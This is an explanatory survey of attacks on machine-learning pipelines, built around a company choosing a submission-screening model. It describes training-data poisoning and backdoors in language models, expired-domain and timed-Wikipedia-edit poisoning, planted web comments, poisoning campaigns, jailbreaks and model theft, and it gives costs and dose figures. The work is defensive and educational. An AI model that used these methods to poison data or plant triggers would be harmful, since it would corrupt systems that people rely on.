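# Attacks on how machine-learning systems are trained, tested and used to make decisions

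## What the learning pipeline is and who can tamper with it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, a programmer collects messages that people have already sorted, then runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until it sorts most of them the same way. The learning pipeline runs from collecting the data, through training and testing the model, to using its output in a decision. Much of what enters the pipeline comes from strangers, some of whom want a particular result. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what these people can do and what might stop them.

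Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a simple filter and leave the message readable. Many recent papers date it to 2014, when researchers showed that changes to a photograph too slight to notice could make a deep neural network misidentify its contents. Spam filters and intrusion detectors were the early targets, and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from work on them.

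### A company with two models

Suppose a company publishes articles by freelance writers and receives several thousand submissions each month, many of them spam. Its editors want a model to sort them, so the company decides to train one language model itself, buy another from a supplier, and keep whichever does better.

A language model learns in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Then, in a smaller phase called post-training, hired labellers write good answers or pick the better of two, and developers adjust the model towards what the labellers preferred. The company carries out both phases for its own model, finishing with training on several thousand old submissions that labellers have marked as spam or genuine. The supplier's model has already been through pretraining and general post-training,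 so the company only fine-tunes it, which means giving it a short further round of training on the same marked submissions.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the training step as a search. Given examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x is a submission and y its label, the algorithm picks from a set F of candidate functions

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

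or in words, the function with the smallest total loss ℓ, a number that grows as answers depart from labels. A small total proves little by itself, since a lookup table of all the examples would score perfectly and be useless on a new submission. The company therefore holds back 1,000 marked submissions, trains without them, and measures both models there. This is held-out testing. Going from that measurement to next month's submissions takes one more assumption, stationarity: the data to come must follow the same distribution as the data in hand. An attacker can break it deliberately, by changing the examples in the sum or by changing what arrives afterwards.

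The company also looks at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and at a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. The supplier's model ranks first on all of them. It gives each submission a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the company rejects a submission. For illustration, suppose 100 of the 1,000 held-out submissions are spam. A threshold of 0.5 might catch 90 of them and reject 45 of the 900 genuine ones, a false positive rate of 5%. A threshold of 0.9 might catch 60 and reject 9 genuine ones, a rate of 1%. Once the screener is running, editors and readers report its mistakes, and the company retrains it on their reports every month.

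### Attacks on learning and attacks on the result

Using network intrusion detection as their example, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks by whether they influence learning. Causative attacks alter the training process through the training data. Exploratory attacks look for weaknesses in an already trained system by probing it with trial inputs or analysing it offline. Either kind can target one particular item or any suitable item. Either can also attack integrity, by getting something bad accepted, or availability, by causing so many errors that the owner abandons the system. A spammer trying to get one particular advertisement published is making a targeted attack on integrity. A rival publisher who floods the monthly retraining with false reports, hoping the editors will switch the screener off, is attempting a causative attack on availability.

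The monthly retraining helps the system adapt to change, but Barreno and colleagues pointed out that continued learning also gives an attacker repeated chances to shape a system, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice. They proposed testing each newly trained system on a set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. If the system missed too many, someone might have interfered with its training. They described their defences as speculative, and this one can detect damage only near the cases included in the test set.

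Later writers called causative attacks poisoning and exploratory attacks evasion, and Biggio and Roli treat the terms as equivalent. They don't match exactly, because probing a model in order to copy it is exploratory in the 2006 sense but isn't evasion. Poisoning here means changing what a model learns by tampering with its training data, its feedback or the training process. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The usual example is an image classifier that works normally until someone adds a small square of white pixels to the picture, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. A good trigger is rare in ordinary data, since a common one would activate the backdoor by accident and arouse suspicion. Evasion means altering an item so that it gets past an unchanged detector. A detector is any classifier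 that flags unwanted items, such as the company's screener.

### Threat models

Whether the screener is safe depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and Biggio and Roli express it mathematically. The attacker's knowledge is a list θ = (D, X, f, w) of the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The attacker may know each of these exactly or have only a substitute for it. The attacker's capability is a set Φ of permitted changes. Some changes are excluded because they would defeat the attacker's purpose, such as removing the advertisement from spam. The best attack is the permitted set of altered items D′ that maximizes the attacker's objective A(D′, θ). The same formula covers poisoning, where D′ goes into the training set, and evasion, where it goes into the queue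 of submissions.

In a "zero-knowledge" attack, the attacker can only submit items and see the system's verdicts. Biggio and Roli qualify the term because anyone who knows what a system is for can guess roughly what data it learned from and which features it uses.

Research on malicious PDF detectors shows how much the threat model matters. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector, attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could conceive, and got almost nothing past it. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear form made it robust, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and his colleagues then designed a successful attack for nonlinear models that followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

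The same reasoning applies to the company's choice between its two models. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of an attack, such as the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The curves for two models can cross, because the model that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy faster under one. The company's held-out test measured accuracy only without an attack.

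*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a fuller scheme. It separates predictive from generative systems, then classifies attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It adds privacy to the goals of integrity and availability, which covers extracting confidential data or the model itself. For generative systems it also adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything including the parameters, to black-box, where the attacker sees little more than the model's answers.

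Grouping attacks by the attacker's capabilities is the most practical approach for someone guarding a pipeline, because it shows which points of access to watch. An attacker targeting a predictive system may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send it queries. An attacker who poisons training data may or may not be able to set the labels of the poisoned examples. With generative systems, an attacker may also control outside resources, such as web pages that a model reads while composing an answer. Backdoor attacks are unusual because the attacker must intervene both in training, to plant the behaviour, and in use, to present the trigger.

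Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as a deployment-stage attack because it happens after learning is over. It still belongs in an account of the pipeline because it targets a decision process that people depend on. The editors read only what the screener passes, and genuine writers compete for space with whatever slipped through. Evasion is also common in practice. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who used masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

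Poisoning is harder to carry out, since the attacker needs a way to influence training, but it has happened. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after users' messages corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter. People also uploaded doctored samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which led to that family being misclassified. All three systems were learning continuously from data that strangers sent them.

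The stage between training and deployment, when the company tested its models and picked one, gets little attention in these schemes. A person can corrupt that choice without touching the model or its inputs. The gap is easy to miss because "test time" and "testing data" in this literature usually refer to the inputs a model receives in use, and rarely to benchmarks.

### How these attacks differ from attacks on a finished system

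Most of the other attacks in the taxonomy target a finished model without changing it. Crafted inputs are items that someone has altered to force an error, for example to evade a detector. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. Model theft, or extraction, means sending a model many queries and building a copy from the answers.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Who bears the harm | Do ordinary tests reveal it? | What repair costs |
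|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning to lower accuracy | Before or during training | Some training data or feedback | Until the owner retrains on clean data | The owner and everyone screened | Usually, because accuracy falls sharply | Cleaning the data and retraining |
| Targeted poisoning and backdoors | Before or during training, and again in use for a backdoor | Some training data, or the model or its code | As long as the model is in use, sometimes through later fine-tuning | People affected by the chosen decisions, including customers of other buyers | Rarely, because accuracy elsewhere looks normal | Finding the cause, then repairing, retraining or replacing the model |
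| Tampering with a test or ranking | Before the buyer chooses | Test questions, the scoring or the votes | As long as buyers trust the score | Buyers, and makers of better models | No, because the test is the target | A fresh test; the model needs no change |
| Crafted inputs, including evasion | During use | The attacker's own item, sometimes with trial queries | One decision, though the method may work again | People who rely on the decision | Only if the tests include attacks | Extra training on attacks, usually with some loss of accuracy |
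| Jailbreaks | During use | An ordinary user's access | One conversation, though the prompt may work again | Anyone the output helps to injure, and the developer | Only if testers try to break the rules | New filters or more training |
| Model theft | During use | Many queries | Permanently, since nobody can recall a copy | The owner, and others if the copy helps a later attack | No, because the model still works as before | Query limits, which a determined attacker can get round |

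As the column on ordinary tests shows, those tests catch some kinds of poisoning more reliably than others. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack meant to make a model perform badly overall generally shows up in standard measures of accuracy, whereas targeted poisoning and backdoors affect few inputs and can leave those measures looking normal. Researchers have also built backdoors that survived a buyer's fine-tuning of a pretrained model, and others that survived additional safety training. So a company that buys a model and adapts it cannot assume that this removed any backdoors.

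The effects of tampering with training do not always last, though. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model by sending in updates, most backdoors fade if the compromised devices stop taking part. Attacks on finished systems can also be hard to fix. Blocking one crafted input is easy, but defences against the whole class have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 published defences by tailoring its attacks to them.

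### Who has a hand on what

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is security researchers' shorthand for "systematisation of knowledge", lists eight roles in the pipeline: the owners of raw data, the people who assemble it, the suppliers of code, the suppliers of models, the trainer, the model's owner, the service that runs the model and the client who uses it. The company's case also involves labellers, benchmark makers and voters. The outsiders, and the insiders whose work the company rarely checks, can change the following.

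- Web authors write the text that both models met in pretraining. They can alter a page before a developer copies it, but they cannot make the developer keep the copy.
- Labellers decide which old submissions count as spam and, in post-training, which answers count as good. Wrong labels alone can mislead a model about a few chosen cases. Ruining its accuracy overall that way may take a large share of them.
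- Users who give feedback, here the editors and readers, reach the model again at every retraining. A false report in March can become part of the April model.
- The model supplier has the widest reach, with control of the data, the code and the parameters. The company often cannot inspect parameters for hidden flaws as it could inspect source code. Whoever wrote the training software has some of the same power.
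- Benchmark makers choose the questions, the reference answers and the scoring rule, and any of these can favour one model by design or by mistake.
- Voters on the leaderboard change nothing except a ranking, but the company used the ranking to choose.
- The people being screened control only their own submissions. They do see the verdict, and they can revise and try again.

How often an attacker can query the model varies a good deal between systems. Duddu and colleagues distinguish attackers who get no access to the model, a single query, a fixed number of queries or unlimited queries. An attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, and it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per input. A screener that stops 99 of 100 spam articles on the first try may stop far fewer if spammers can keep resubmitting them.

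### When one attack helps another

Duddu and colleagues warn that judging risks in isolation can substantially underestimate the harm, so the company could miss some of it if a different team signed off each stage. They study collusion, which they define as explicit coordination in which attackers use the results of one attack to improve another. They collected 28 papers on combining poisoning with a later attack and 12 on combining two attacks on a trained model.

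Poisoning helps later attackers mainly through memorisation. Poisoned examples can make a model memorise unusual records and increase the difference between its responses to training records and to new ones. Membership tests use that difference to infer whether a given person's record was in the training data, so poisoning makes them more effective. In the surveyed papers, poisoning also made evasion easier, helped attackers infer sensitive attributes or reconstruct training data, and made models treat demographic groups more unequally.

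They predicted that model theft would be the exception and tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one model on clean pictures and others on pictures with a backdoor, then copied each by querying it up to 25,000 times. With all 25,000 queries, the copy of the clean model classified 56% of new pictures correctly, and the copy of the least poisoned model 35%. Much of this difference came from copying a damaged model, since the poisoned original was itself only 34% accurate, compared with 62% for the clean one. Agreement between copy and original also fell, from 67% to 40%, which is better evidence that the copying itself was less successful.

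Other combinations made a weak attack strong. In one experiment, the attacker had to guess whether a racial group made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a training set. An attacker who prepared by training practice models independently was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy rose above 90% when the practice models were extracted from the target. The gains in other experiments were smaller, and all five experiments used image classifiers. Duddu and colleagues call their method of predicting collusion a heuristic based on correlations, and they have not tested how well it works on language models.

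They also found that access can make collusion unnecessary, because an attacker who already has the model's parameters doesn't need anyone to steal them. If the company's supplier publishes its model for anyone to download, every spammer has that access from the start.

Even without those experiments, there is a case against checking each stage separately. A backdoor in the supplier's model does nothing until a writer submits the trigger, so the team that vets the purchase sees normal accuracy and the team that watches submissions sees only one odd article get through. The held-out test can also miss tampering, because the company drew its 1,000 test submissions from the same pile as its training examples. If a dishonest labeller had already labelled that pile, the model that best learned the false labels would score higher.

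## Judging whether web text is safe to train on

The company's staff can read several thousand old submissions, but nobody can read all the web text that goes into pretraining, so automatic rules decide which pages to keep. An outsider who wants to poison the model has to get text onto a page that the developer will copy, then get it past those rules. For years, most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could do both and studied what happened afterwards.

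### How a web page becomes training data

The process starts with crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Instead of crawling the web themselves, many developers download Common Crawl, a public web archive. It comes out monthly, and each release contains roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it and doesn't run the page's scripts, so the archive lacks anything those scripts would load in a browser.

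Extraction software then pulls the readable text out of the page's code and discards menus and other clutter. After that, filters remove whole pages. For Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI, simple rules remove pages from blocked addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps pages that are probably in English, and a small classifier scores the remaining pages for quality. Developers also run deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a page.

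An outsider can put text on the web by publishing a website, taking over an abandoned web address, editing a page that anyone may edit, or commenting on somebody else's page. What happens to the text after that depends on software that the outsider doesn't control. Finding poisoned text on the web, or even in Common Crawl, therefore doesn't show that any model learned from it.

### Expired addresses and timed edits

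In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could be sure of getting bad data into a dataset.

One attack targets large image datasets. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, their makers often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names in those addresses expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domain names had already expired when it was released. On that day, anyone could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

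To learn whether people still downloaded from such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired addresses and answered every request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack changed the model's label for the chosen picture in 60% of cases. They trained only one model, so they tried the attack once for each picture.

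Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalized version permanently. The snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed edits to be captured. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they thought an attacker was unlikely to reach these rates in practice because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusers.

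They found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-address attack. In one dataset of about 3 million pictures, only one domain had changed both owners and images, and its new owner was just serving advertisements.

### The odds for a comment on someone else's page

Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the rest of the web, and at comment sections in particular. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training set as a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

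P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in one Common Crawl release for signs of comment software. For the other two figures, Graf and colleagues took archived pages, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering steps. Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% passed all three, and deduplication made no difference.

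The filters offered little protection against the planted text itself. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, and Graf and colleagues judged the difference from pages with planted text insignificant. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment is kept or removed along with the article above it.

An attacker who wants n documents in the training set must attempt n/p pages, where p is the probability of inclusion. In a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. With p = 0.0013, getting that many included would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of the pages have comments, so the attacker would end up posting about 6,500 comments.

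The true odds are probably worse for the attacker. Graf and colleagues confirmed that comments show up in extracted text by testing private copies of common website software, not live websites, so spam filters and moderators could not intervene. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those pages, the probability falls to about 0.03%, and 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. The sample also consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas an attacker can't know which pages it will visit next. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently.

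Graf and colleagues compared their figure of 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% to show that comments could affect more documents. The comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

Online advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but they failed as a way to get those words into training data. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement, because scripts load the advertisements later. When Graf and colleagues opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that the extraction software couldn't read. The little text it did extract was not the advertisers' own.

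Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in about 250 to 310 documents, and had a model paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph. Garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents and verbatim repetition in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to call them up survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works fairly well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but poorly against false claims in ordinary prose.

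### What the comments did to small models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would change a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

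When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model's preference rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, then removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model 2.6 percentage points above a clean one and the smallest 7.4 points above. The larger models kept less than 15% of the original shift, compared with about 40% for the smallest.

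This is encouraging for developers, though 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards and the trend may not continue. The doses were also much larger than 250 comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 short comments. At that dose, the preference rose by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

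### Public campaigns

Several groups now openly try to mislead AI systems. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may have learned it in training, and the falsehood can then last as long as the model. If the chatbot instead found it by searching the web, the answer can change as soon as the page does.

Timing often shows which of these happened. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through live search, since developers don't retrain their models overnight.

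The same goes for a Reddit group about poisoning AI that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that coordinated posts caused a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies to appear for a time in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. The summary has since been corrected, apparently without retraining a model, and the episode provides no evidence that the posts affected a trained model. Reddit has left the group alone on the grounds that it is clearly satire, though people can recognise that more easily than the search tool could.

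Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, targets training. According to Futurism, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow them collect computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. They say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. It is unknown how many websites took part or how much of the code developers filtered out. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which noted that nobody had measured the output of such tools before, collected Poison Fountain's code to check it against the filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. This test can show whether the code would get into a training set. Showing that it affects a trained model would take a further experiment, and none has been published.

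There is more evidence for Nightshade, a method of altering pictures so that an image generator trained on them responds wrongly to particular prompts. *Nightshade* (2023) showed in experiments that this was feasible on text-to-image models. The stated hope was that such tools would push developers to license artists' work instead of taking it. The experiments don't show whether artists' altered pictures have changed any commercial generator. As with a comment, that depends on whether the pictures are collected and get through filtering.

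### The Pravda dispute

The biggest argument is about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites mostly repeat Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, believed the sites were aimed at chatbots.

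In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts, had chosen obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

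Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test of four chatbots, using 13 prompts and repeated trials from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions about stories that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They concluded that data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, explained the results, and that nobody had successfully "groomed" the chatbots.

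Data voids explain the citations well, but the test couldn't rule out an effect on training, because the chatbots used web search and a claim learned in training would leave no citation. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can create a topic that nobody else covers and then publish about it.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which every question came from such a gap. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. One question was whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village. Russian state media had reported the capture only weeks earlier, so any answer probably came from search. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes answered yes and other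 times found no evidence for the claim.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger audit of five models, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models still sometimes cited Pravda sites. Much of the difference between 70% and under 10% comes from the choice of questions, so neither number is a general rate at which chatbots spread propaganda. People asking ordinary questions should expect a rate closer to Greene and Shapiro's.

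None of these audits examined the training data, but DFRLab did. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

Tests with older propaganda had mixed results. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word when given its opening sentence. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Articles on a set of pro-Chinese sites never reached the archive because they loaded by script. DFRLab wrote that Pravda's presence would "almost certainly" skew future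 models, but its results don't support so strong a claim. Even if a model has memorised an article, it may not treat the article's claims as true or answer users differently.

The best evidence for that stronger claim concerns Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open web collection to state-coordinated media. They then gave Llama-2-13b, an older open model, additional pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. So propaganda can shift a trained model, but the extra training delivered it in concentrated form, while 40,000 Pravda pages would be scattered among billions of others. No published experiment has shown that Pravda changed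 a trained model's answers, though its effect on live search is well documented.

### Checks a data team can make

The company's data team can start by storing a snapshot of exactly what it trains on and recording a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the dataset is only a list of web addresses, its maker can publish the hashes, and the team can discard any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of the datasets they had studied, the makers added such hashes to six of the datasets.

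This stops the expired-address attack, but it also throws out many usable pictures. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded one dataset again after five years, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Looser fingerprints that tolerate resizing would keep more pictures, but an attacker can fool them.

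Hashes also don't show whether the original text was trustworthy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl, however, has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

In such cases, the team has to rely on source records. For each document, it can record the address, the crawl date, the domain's owner at that time, and whether the text came from the main article or from a visitor. A domain whose owner and content changed at the same time deserves a closer look. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added comments. The records also let the team find everything from a source that later turns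 out to be bad, though removing the text's influence from a trained model is much harder than removing the text from the dataset.

*TildeOpen LLM* used source information to exclude domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Blocking by address works less well when other sites carry the same stories. In a small test of live search, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change.

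Finally, the team can test its own filters with harmless marked text, much as Graf and colleagues did. It inserts recognisable sentences into stored copies of web pages, never into other people's live sites, and counts how many remain after filtering. If its filters behave like Dolma 3's, about 40 of 1,000 marked comments should remain. If the team inserted only 20, none would remain nearly half the time, and it might wrongly conclude that its filters block everything.

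A random code used as a mark is easy to search for, but rewriting removes most such codes, so a test that uses only codes would make the pipeline look safer than it is. Ordinary sentences about an invented product would give a more accurate result. The team should place marks in main articles as well as in comments, because a site's owner can write the whole page.

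## Judging what poisoned text would do to the trained model

If a filter test shows that some planted text would reach the training set, the company's data team has to work out what that text could do. The team needs to know how much poisoned text it takes to change a model, and whether ordinary tests would reveal the change.

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat private text from its prompt, and one biased its comparisons of products or facts. The fourth, meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not survive post-training. The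 gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%. If attackers always need the same percentage, larger training sets are safer, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, more than most attackers could place.

### Why a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour alone

Training lowers a model's total loss, but triggers are so rare in clean text that the model's response to them barely affects its loss on clean examples. Each poisoned document moves the parameters towards the attacker's behaviour, and hardly any clean document moves them back. A large model has enough parameters to learn the attacker's response to the trigger while behaving almost the same on other text.

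Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how nearly, using a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. It separates two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud, shifts those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The trained classifier's accuracy on clean points is then

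accuracy = Φ(S) + O(π²)

where Φ(S) is the accuracy without poison and O(π²) is a change that shrinks with the square of π. The classifier's weights do change in proportion to π, but the change helps one clean class about as much as it hurts the other. At π = 0.1%, π² is one in a million.

They also worked out how conspicuous the trigger has to be. If the classifier can only use fixed features of the data, the required trigger strength α grows as π^(−1/2) as the poisoned share π shrinks, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn new features, as neural networks do, α grows as π^(−1/4), and the trigger need only be about three times as strong, because one of the learned features becomes a detector for it. Neural networks trained on three small image collections showed the same advantage for feature learning.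 The theory covers only the share of data poisoned, so it doesn't establish whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much poisoning damages a language model's ordinary quality. It compares the perplexity on clean text of matched models trained with and without corrupted text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In a smooth mathematical model, the damage should grow as ε², where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. This is because a fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change in its parameters raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that change.

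In the real models, the damage followed a different power of ε, Cε^a, where a was not a whole number and both a and C varied with model size and training time. The damage still shrinks towards zero as ε does. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than a backdoor needs and didn't measure backdoors, so applying their curve to the doses discussed next means extrapolating far below the shares they tested.

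### Gibberish from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. Extra runs gave the two smaller sizes half or twice as much text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated each set-up with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run.

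Souly and colleagues tested poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, averaged over 300 prompts. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100. These are averages, so they don't show how often a single attempt would work.

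The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The share of poison was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard run. That share was more than 20 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the attack worked on both. The timing also suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. Charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show the gibberish starting once a model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total.

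In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained open model, Pythia-6.9B, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. One poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the original model on each of eight standard benchmarks.

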